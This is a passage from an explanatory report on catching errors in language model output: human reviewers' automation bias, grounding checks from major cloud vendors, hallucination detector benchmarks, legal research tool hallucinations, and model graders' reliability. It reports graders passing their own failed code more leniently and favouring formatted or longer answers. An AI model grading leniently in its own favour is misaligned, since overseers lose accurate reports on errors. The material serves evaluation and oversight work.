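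### Automation bias, rare errors and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people overlook problems that the system fails to flag or act on its bad advice. Both could have affected the doctors. The draft about the child offered a plausible diagnosis, and nothing in it pointed to the dangerous one.

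The bias can lead people to abandon correct judgments. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment inspired by drone warfare, in which participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants. Their first answers were mostly right. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed.

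Reviewers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects several from earlier studies. Users treat fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is accurate, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually give the right result, but they miss the errors a language model is likely to make, since its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones.

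Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes long-standing research showing that people who monitor equipment get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on longer. Biro and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for their results, because most of the drafts the doctors saw were fine. Improving a model may therefore weaken a business's human check on it. A sample of the same size will contain fewer errors, and the reviewer may also recognize a smaller share of them.

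In the coding experiment, participants' alertness may have faded quickly after they met an obvious defect, which made the checks fail. When a hidden defect came in the very next task, they resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These counts are small and cover only part of the data. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after they had met an obvious one (39% and 40%).

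There is less evidence on fatigue. Medical Economics lists burnout and workload among the possible reasons for the doctors' misses, but the simulation did not separate their effects from the effect of trust in the drafts. In the coding experiment, people did better in the second half of the session than in the first, so tiredness was not the main influence on their performance over six tasks. That result is weak evidence of how fatigue affects someone who has to clear hundreds of alerts every working day.

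### Checklists and visible sources

A list of possible errors can remind reviewers to look for things they would otherwise skip. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) presents one for systems that answer questions about scientific papers. The researchers worked with three experts to sort the problems in 68 questions and answers into 20 error patterns in seven categories. They then watched 10 other scientists judge answers about the scientists' own papers.

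The scientists noticed incorrect or incomplete answers without prompting. The list appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. They had written the papers themselves, so it is hard to imagine better-qualified reviewers, and even they missed things. But the study was qualitative and included 10 people, and a second look at an answer may reveal new problems even without a list.

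Expertise and checklists probably work best together. In an example from the development of one checklist, an answer about tests of a microphone array left out the main early test. A model developer noted that important information was missing. An expert on the array saw that the answer also had the tests in the wrong order, and the developer could not have found the right order in any checklist.

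Checklists may have helped in the legal study, although it didn't test their effect separately. Both groups of students worked through an explicit list of requirements, which the court does not normally use. Even the unassisted students rejected more defective cases than the court had, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that the list may partly explain this, along with the extra time.

Showing reviewers the source material without the AI's conclusion can also help. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of AI assistance on the 280 difficult sentences. Only one, which showed search results and quotations without a verdict, significantly improved the raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw it did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

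Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 85% on sentences the AI judged correctly but lowered it on those the AI got wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Adding a confidence score did not fix this. A business that wants an independent check should therefore consider showing reviewers the documents before the model's answer, although this takes longer and Jain and colleagues did not test that exact order.

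The benefit disappeared in a later round, when raters from the same pool had had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations alone no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A company that tests its review screen on new staff could easily keep a feature that later makes experienced staff less accurate.

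### Warnings, planted errors and second reviewers

Telling people that AI makes mistakes has a limited effect. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. According to Scientific American, students warned about summaries checked them more often, but the warning about math made no significant difference. Some students said they already trusted the tool's math, and some blamed the time limit. In an experiment at the Wharton School, feedback on each answer and cash rewards for correct ones both reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

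A business can also plant known errors among the outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers would then encounter errors more often, and the business could estimate what share of errors they catch. Direct trials of this method on reviewers of language model output are hard to find.

The closest evidence is again from Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants halfway through the session how their first three solutions had actually performed. The share of hidden defects resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though participants' confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the rise, because there was no comparison group without the feedback. If the alertness that follows a failure does fade after a single correct task, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers attentive. Each one takes review time, and the business would have to keep all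 of them from reaching customers.

Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers drawn from databases. Checks based on fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks that used a model stopped 70% to 90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. People may differ from software here, but whoever invents the test errors will tend to invent ones they know how to recognize. Real errors from past incidents would probably make a fairer test.

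A second reviewer helps if the two people tend to miss different errors. In the first round of the DeepMind experiments, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised this to 80.6% but required more than five times the labor. Practice later improved individual raters' accuracy by more than voting had added.

Adding reviewers helps least with the errors that most people miss. In the coding experiment, 75% of participants resolved the hidden defect in one task, but only 8% resolved it in another. At those rates, at least one of two people working independently would catch the first defect about 94% of the time and the second about 15% of the time. These estimates are optimistic if the second person knows that a colleague has already approved the work. Two reviews failed to stop the AI errors in a court filing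 by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

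## What do retrieval and grounding checks catch?

A grounding check uses software to compare an answer with the documents retrieved for it. Software can check every answer, whereas human reviewers see only a fraction of a busy system's answers and miss many of the errors in those. The quality of the retrieved documents limits how well the check can work.

### How retrieval works

A shoe shop might have a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. Before customers use it, software splits the shop's policies and help pages into short passages and indexes them. A simple index lists the words in each passage. Many systems also convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

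When a customer asks "Can I get my money back on these boots?", the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, because without retrieval the model has only what it learned in training.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Splitting a document can separate a rule from its exception, and the search can rank the wrong passage first. Even with the right passage, the model may answer from its training instead, especially if the passage gives an exception to a general rule the model learned from thousands of texts.

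### How a grounding check works

A typical check splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. Some checks make this comparison with an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Others use a general language model. The check turns the results into a score, and the business decides what happens to answers that score too low.

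Suppose the shop's search returns this passage: "Customers may return shoes within 30 days of delivery with proof of purchase. We deduct a $6 handling fee from every refund." The chatbot's answer makes three claims, and the check gives each a support score from 0 to 1 (the scores here are invented).

| Claim in the answer | Matching text in the passage | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| You can return the boots within 30 days of delivery | "within 30 days of delivery" | 0.97 |
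| You will need your receipt | "with proof of purchase" | 0.75 |
| We pay for return postage | None | 0.20 |

If the shop flags claims that score below 0.5, it catches only the false promise about postage. At a threshold of 0.1, it catches nothing. At 0.8, it also flags the claim about the receipt, which is close enough to the policy for most customers. If the shop blocks every answer that contains a flagged claim, the 0.8 threshold would block this answer even if the chatbot had never mentioned postage.

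How a check combines scores also affects which errors it catches. RAGAS, an open-source tool, reports the share of claims that the passages support, as *GSAR* (2026) explains. Here that is two out of three, or 0.67, so the answer would pass a minimum of 0.6 and fail a minimum of 0.7. But an answer with nine supported claims and one false promise would score 0.9 and pass both. One method in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), from Thomson Reuters, avoids this by judging the whole answer by its worst sentence. However, a long answer has more sentences that could set off a false alarm.

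No threshold suits every business. A sensible way to choose one is to tune it on one set of labeled answers and test it on another, as the software vendor FlowX did for *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026). Testing it on the same answers would make the check look better than it is.

### What the main products do

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell grounding checks that businesses can add to their systems. The check in Amazon's Bedrock service gives each answer separate scores for grounding and relevance to the question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. In one AWS example, a bank customer asks about charges on a checking account and the chatbot gives the late-payment fee on a credit card. The answer is grounded because the fee is in the source, but it is irrelevant to the question.

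The business sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and Bedrock either blocks answers that fall short or only reports them. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for some uses. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance in its example, and warns that higher thresholds block more responses.

The default version of Bedrock's grounding check lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, and it does not support chat. A second version allows for such inferences and phrasing, but it can score the same answer differently, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching. Both versions accept up to 100,000 characters of source text and 5,000 characters of answer. If the chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the user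 may read an irrelevant answer before the check flags it.

Google's check treats each sentence as one claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* explains that the overall score is roughly the share of claims that are grounded, and that each supported sentence is linked to the passages that support it. In one example, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then says in a second sentence that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54, and the second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film. A reader can see which sentence failed but still has to work out which part is wrong.

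Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live use, which gives a yes-or-no result, and a slower mode that explains what it flagged. Microsoft has optimized the check for English. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction drops the date, so the customer cannot tell that the figure may be years old.

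When the correction feature came out, The Decoder reported that Microsoft had cautioned that the feature makes text more consistent with the sources but does not guarantee accuracy. Microsoft advises businesses to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

Automatic correction also can fix only the answers that the detector flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, so the system did not try to repair them. It is unclear how well the repairs worked on the rest, because the automatic graders often gave conflicting results.

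### How many errors do detectors catch?

None of the three product guides gives a rate of missed errors or false alarms, so a buyer has to look for those in outside tests. The most informative recent test covers general methods rather than the products. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on several sets of answers that models had written from supplied documents. Most of the researchers work at Amazon.

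The paper used an existing dataset, RAGTruth, and built a new one, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 answers and much longer documents. The table shows three of the paper's methods. The false alarm rates are calculated from its reported precision, sensitivity and accuracy.

| Method | RAGTruth questions: errors caught | RAGTruth questions: good answers flagged | TRIVIA+: errors caught | TRIVIA+: good answers flagged |
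|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, asked to compare the answer with the documents | 86% | 21% | 82% | 29% |
| Small model trained on labeled examples | 70% | 9% | 77% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, checking the answer against repeated attempts | 92% | 73% | 73% | 23% |

All three methods catch most of the errors, but they flag many good answers. Stronger models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the exact numbers are dated. TRIVIA+ is also harder than ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which a model's answer looked unlike the reference answer.

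The detectors did far better on artificial errors. The small trained model scored 99.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, on HaluEval, where researchers had prompted a model to write wrong answers. It scored about 67% on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the errors had arisen naturally. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor also explains where the test errors came from.

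Every detector did worse on longer documents. On TRIVIA+, Claude's F1 fell from 0.71 when the source text was under 1,000 characters to 0.62 when it was over 5,000, only two or three pages. The small trained model fell from 0.73 to 0.50. People also found the task hard, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time after training. The final labels combined several people's answers, but some apparent detector errors may still be labeling errors.

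*HalluGuard* (2025), which introduces a small detector, reports better specificity. On RAGTruth, the detector caught 77.7% of unsupported claims and correctly passed 90.7% of supported ones. A business might produce 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them with errors that the documents do not support. If those rates held for whole answers, the detector would catch about 155 of the errors and raise about 910 false alarms, so roughly one flag in seven would mark a real error.

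Tests of the commercial products come mostly from their competitors. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested tools on seven models' answers to 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers. Blue Guardrails' own product classified 94.4% of the answers correctly. Amazon's check was the best of the other tools at 62.3%, and the lowest score was 53.6%. About 45% of the answers contained a hallucination, so a tool that never flagged anything would have scored about 55%.

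Blue Guardrails ran the test on its own benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation. For Amazon's check and two others, it chose the thresholds that gave the best F1, which can flag too much and lower accuracy. Regardless of the scoring, Microsoft's check could process only 294 of the 483 answers, because the documents behind the others were longer than 55,000 characters. An older version of Microsoft's guide gives the same limit.

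Shelf, which sells software for managing company knowledge, also tested Microsoft's check. The check caught 35% of the wrong answers Shelf had planted, and 27% of its flags were false alarms. In Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, Microsoft's check scores 0.65 and Guardrails AI's own check ranks first with 0.77. These comparisons are a poor basis for choosing a product, so a buyer has good reason to run its own test.

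### Legal research tools

The best-known test of retrieval in commercial products comes from law. Magesh and colleagues wrote roughly 200 questions and registered them publicly before putting them to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and GPT-4 without access to documents. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

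Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third of questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free", which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

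The often-repeated range of 17% to 33% describes products from spring 2024 and is not an error rate for ordinary legal work. More than a third of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and another 22 contained a false premise. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters found a lower rate in its own tests, and quotes a blog's complaint that the companies did not make their data public.

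Later evidence is patchier. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still gives the 2024 range for commercial tools. It also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. But that test covered general chatbots, which lawyers can use without a legal database.

Court cases show that the newer legal tools can still contribute to errors. In April 2026, a US appeals court found that a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel cited real cases but contained false quotations. Such cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other briefs had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a paper on AI surveys of state law, notes that consumer chatbots account for most of the reported incidents, which is consistent with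 retrieval reducing errors.

### What a grounding check cannot see

A false answer can get a perfect grounding score if its source is outdated, like the old help page on returns. Even a carefully maintained database can contain false material. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases to the opinion as an appendix. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the fake case's full text to their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days, but until then a system that retrieved the text could have given a fully grounded answer about an invented case.

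The check also cannot use a passage that the search failed to fetch. Suppose a separate page on the shop's site rules out refunds on sale items, but the search returns only the general policy. The chatbot tells a customer that sale boots are refundable, and the passage it has supports the answer. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake in the legal test. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes in criminal law, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term.

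To find such failures, a team has to test retrieval separately, using questions for which someone has marked the passages it should return. *GaRAGe*, by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, is a related public test with 2,366 questions and over 35,000 labeled passages. It measures whether a model uses only the relevant passages and whether it declines to answer when they are not enough.

Some checks also miss citations that don't support the claims beside them. Amazon's check combines all the source documents before scoring an answer, so it could pass a claim that one document supports even if the chatbot cited a different one that doesn't. Google's check reduces this risk by supplying its own citations.

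In law, even a source that supports a claim word for word may be the wrong source. Lexis+ AI answered one question about abortion law by citing a real case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal check should consider a source's date, jurisdiction and status. A check that only compares wording considers none of these. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer must open and understand the source to notice them.

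The check also misses omissions. If the shop's chatbot dropped its promise about postage, every remaining claim would have support, but the customer wouldn't know about the $6 handling fee. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore treats omissions as a separate target from unsupported claims. One way to look for omissions is to list the important facts in the source and search for each one in the answer, though someone still has to decide which facts are important.

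Finally, the source may be an error message. Suppose the shop's order database fails and returns "No records found", and the chatbot tells a customer that the shop has no record of the order. The order exists, but the check passes the claim because it matches the returned text. A grounding check is more likely to catch a chatbot that invents a detailed analysis around an error page, because the invented details don't appear on the page. The more reliable fix for both problems is ordinary software that recognizes a failed lookup and stops the error message from reaching the model as a document.

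### The case for running one anyway

Grounding checks are fast and inexpensive enough to run on every answer. Google says its check responds in under half a second, and businesses don't need the largest models for this work. HalluGuard has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but its average accuracy across several tests was 75.7%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 75.9%. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks. The detector also explains its verdicts.

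A detector that checks every answer can catch far more errors than a small spot check, even if it is often wrong. In the example with 200 errors among 10,000 answers, a detector with HalluGuard's rates would flag about 155 of the errors, while a 1% spot check would include about two. A business is unlikely to want to block all 1,070 or so flagged answers, or pay people to read them in full. But a check that works claim by claim can point a reviewer to the doubtful sentence and the passages that should support it, which shortens the work considerably. Users can be shown the same information. Contextual AI's *Enable Groundedness Score* describes an optional setting that shows ungrounded claims in yellow, so users still get the answer and can see which parts to verify.

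The flags are also useful in bulk, even when most of them are false alarms. In the same example, the detector normally flags about 11% of answers. If a badly worded prompt raised the true share of unsupported answers from 2% to 10%, the share flagged would rise to about 16%. With 10,000 answers a day, that jump is far too large to be chance, so the team could start looking for the cause the next morning without knowing which individual flags were right.

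## How far can a model be trusted to grade another model?

A model grader, unlike a grounding check, can detect that a refund answer leaves out the shop's $6 handling fee, if someone instructs it to check for the fee. It can also judge whether an answer addresses the question or sounds rude, which makes graders attractive for measuring qualities that simpler software can't. But a grader is also a language model and makes mistakes, so a business can rely on one only as far as it has measured those mistakes on answers from its own product.

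A grader usually chooses the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or checks an answer against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Much of the research uses pairs of answers because they are convenient for comparing models. A live system usually produces one answer per request, so pass-or-fail criteria suit it better.

### Building a grader

The shop would start by writing criteria narrow enough to judge with a yes or no, such as "The answer gives the current return deadline" and "An answer about refunds mentions the handling fee". Ordinary code should check any criteria it can, such as a word limit, because it returns the same result every time.

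Next, people who know the policy label a sample of real answers against each criterion. Whoever writes the grading prompt uses some of these labeled answers to improve the prompt and keeps the rest to test it, as with the threshold of a grounding check.

The simplest way to score that test is to count how often the grader and the experts agree, but when errors are rare this flatters even a grader that passes everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

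kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect grader gets 1. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs that human experts have compared, the models agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

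Public rankings of graders also poorly predict how a grader will do on a new task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The shop therefore needs its own test. It should calculate sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, because a single agreement figure can't show whether the grader misses errors or raises false alarms.

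If the results are good enough, the shop can run the grader on live answers, giving it the customer's question and the current policy. Experts should keep labeling a random sample, including answers the grader passed. The shop should repeat the held-out test whenever it changes the grader's model or prompt, the chatbot, or the policy.

### Criteria drift

These steps assume that experts know what they want before they see the answers, but often they don't. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine practitioners who used language models in production to build checks for a simple task where a model picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The researchers' software suggested criteria, participants marked some outputs good or bad, and the software selected the checks that best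 matched those marks.

Participants' standards changed as they worked. Some added criteria when they saw a kind of failure they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another gave an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

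Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. They all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. The software gave both the same check, which looked for a hash sign and suited only the second participant. A more capable model would not have solved this, because nobody had written down which rule applied.

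The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. But the drift came from people's own judgment, so better models are unlikely to remove it. When a business's experts label answers over several weeks, their early labels may follow a different standard from their later ones, and the business should relabel the early ones. A participant who had started with the criteria suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first.

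The same study shows how easily people overlook bad outputs that a grader has passed. When participants reviewed the results on outputs they had not marked, eight of the nine looked mainly at those the checks had rejected. This is a quick way to find good outputs that were wrongly rejected. Someone has to read the outputs that passed to find the bad ones among them, and only one participant did.

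### From flags to an error rate

Suppose the shop's grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it flags 8% of live answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimator converts this into an error rate. It starts from the two parts of the flagged share, which are the errors caught and the false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the estimator:

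true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader flags 320 of the 400 wrong ones and 480 of the 9,600 right ones, a total of 800, so the raw rate of 8% is twice the true rate.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for both the number of answers people labeled and the number the grader scored. In simulations with 200 labeled answers and 1,000 graded ones, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the grader's uncorrected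 rate almost never did.

The interval can be wide. If the shop tested its grader on 200 right answers and 100 wrong answers, then graded 10,000 live answers, the formula would put the true error rate between 0% and about 7.5%. Grading more live answers would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the measured specificity. Testing the grader on 1,000 right answers would narrow the range to between about 2% and 6%.

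The shop might estimate its error rate better without the grader. If its experts read 300 random live answers and found 12 errors, they could put the rate between about 2% and 7%, a narrower range than the grader gives with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues found that a grader improves the estimate only if it is accurate enough for the task, and that it is most likely to help when right and wrong answers are about equally common. None of seven graders was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

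With a grader, the shop can reuse the same 300 labels the next day, while a random sample only describes the day it came from. The grader also flags individual answers that someone can correct. Both benefits depend on the grader's accuracy staying the same.

### When the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on live answers as in the test, and that the experts' labels are right. The table shows how the shop's estimate changes if the grader's sensitivity or specificity changes while the formula still uses 80% and 95%. The true error rate is 4% in every row.

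| The grader on live answers | Answers flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Specificity rises to 97% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Specificity falls to 92% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

A three-point drop in the grader's specificity makes the error rate appear to double, even though the chatbot is as good as before. Such a drop can easily happen with a hosted model, as Kim and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7. If the share of flagged answers falls below 5%, the formula gives a negative error rate, a useful warning that something has changed or the sample is too small.

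A grader's accuracy may also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is the denominator of the correction formula and equals 0 for a grader no better than chance. On biology exam questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B.

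The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a small error in the measured accuracy causes a large error in the estimate. When Fiedler, of the jobs site Indeed, used the same grader accuracy figures for both models, the corrected comparison favored the wrong one with high confidence. A company that switches its chatbot to a new model should therefore measure its grader's accuracy again before deciding whether the new model is better.

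Other corrections also have weaknesses. One family, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the grader's average and adjusts it by the average gap between the grader and the experts on the labeled answers. It performed better than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations with weak graders. But Lee and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment becomes biased when the share of errors in the labeled set differs from that in live use, whereas Rogan–Gladen does not. Businesses often have such a set because they deliberately collect extra errors. Otherwise, at an error rate of 4%, the experts would have to read about 2,500 random answers to find the 100 wrong ones in the shop's test.

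The shop could take some of those wrong answers from complaints instead, but it shouldn't take them from the grader's own flags. The grader has already caught those, so its sensitivity would look almost perfect.

### Do models favor their own answers?

Using the same model to write answers and grade them is convenient, but researchers have long suspected that it inflates the grades. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that software could verify. In one experiment, 12 models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and the researchers counted how often each model passed code that had failed.

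Most models graded their own code more leniently than other models' code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20, but a ratio can be large when both rates are low, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right overall. On a test of simple instructions, such as writing without commas, only two models showed a statistically significant preference for their own work. On medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

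These results don't prove that models recognize and favor their own writing, because a model that gets a question wrong may be bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Graders were often almost as likely to choose the replacement. This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference the researchers measured when they repeated four earlier studies, mostly with older models.

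It is also unclear whether hiding who wrote an answer reduces a grader's preference for its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference disappeared when graders had no information about who had made a choice. Labeling a choice as the grader's own raised its score, even when the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, and hiding names made little difference.

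Missed errors matter more to a business than why the grader missed them. A grader working from an outdated return deadline will pass a chatbot answer that gives the same deadline, even if the grader has no preference for its own work. Giving the grader the current policy should help more with that error than hiding the chatbot's name. A shop can measure the problem by checking what share of its own chatbot's errors the grader catches, since another model's errors may be easier for the grader to spot.

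### Length and formatting

Early studies found that graders preferred long answers, and some newer graders still do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers, one a padded version of the other and nearly three times as long. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter versions.

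Norman and colleagues tested the same four models and 17 others, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict across all the pairs of answers. These were ordinary pairs, which differed in quality as well as length, so the correlation could miss a preference based on length that appears only when the content is equal. Soumik's padded pairs test this more directly, but there were only 50 of them.

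Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik gave the models the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These tests compared pairs, so the effect on a grader with pass-or-fail criteria may be smaller. Still, if a team reformats its chatbot's answers as bullet points and the scores rise, it should ask people to compare some of the old and new answers before concluding that the answers have improved.

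### The same answer can get a different verdict

A grader can pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. Developers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four models on Google's cloud service with both precautions in place, running every comparison ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict 0.13% of the time on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 9.7%.

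Averages are much steadier than single verdicts. Gemini's changes mostly canceled out, and no model went from beating the benchmark's reference answers to losing to them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a more extreme case with two closely matched models. Repeating the same run changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching to a different grader moved the overall score by as much as four points.

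A model grader can give different verdicts on the same item even when the criteria are pass-or-fail. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grader called Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items. Another grader, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of items, all of which it had given close to even odds of passing. A business could send such borderline cases to a person.

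A business could also take a majority vote over several runs of the grading model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs of answers. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. The pairs were deliberately difficult and the temperature was not zero, so most live answers should need fewer runs. Rewording the grading prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and more runs with the same prompt wouldn't reveal this sensitivity to wording.

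The shop can therefore tolerate some instability in a grader that tracks the weekly error rate, but it should be more careful with one that blocks answers, because a customer gets only one verdict. Even a perfectly stable grader may be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two models that gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but clearly favored answers based on the order they appeared in.

### Why more graders add little

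If their mistakes were independent, a business could combine several mediocre graders into a very good panel. Nine independent graders that were each right 68% of the time would almost never all be wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how one sentence bears on another, as an entailment model does in a grounding check. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

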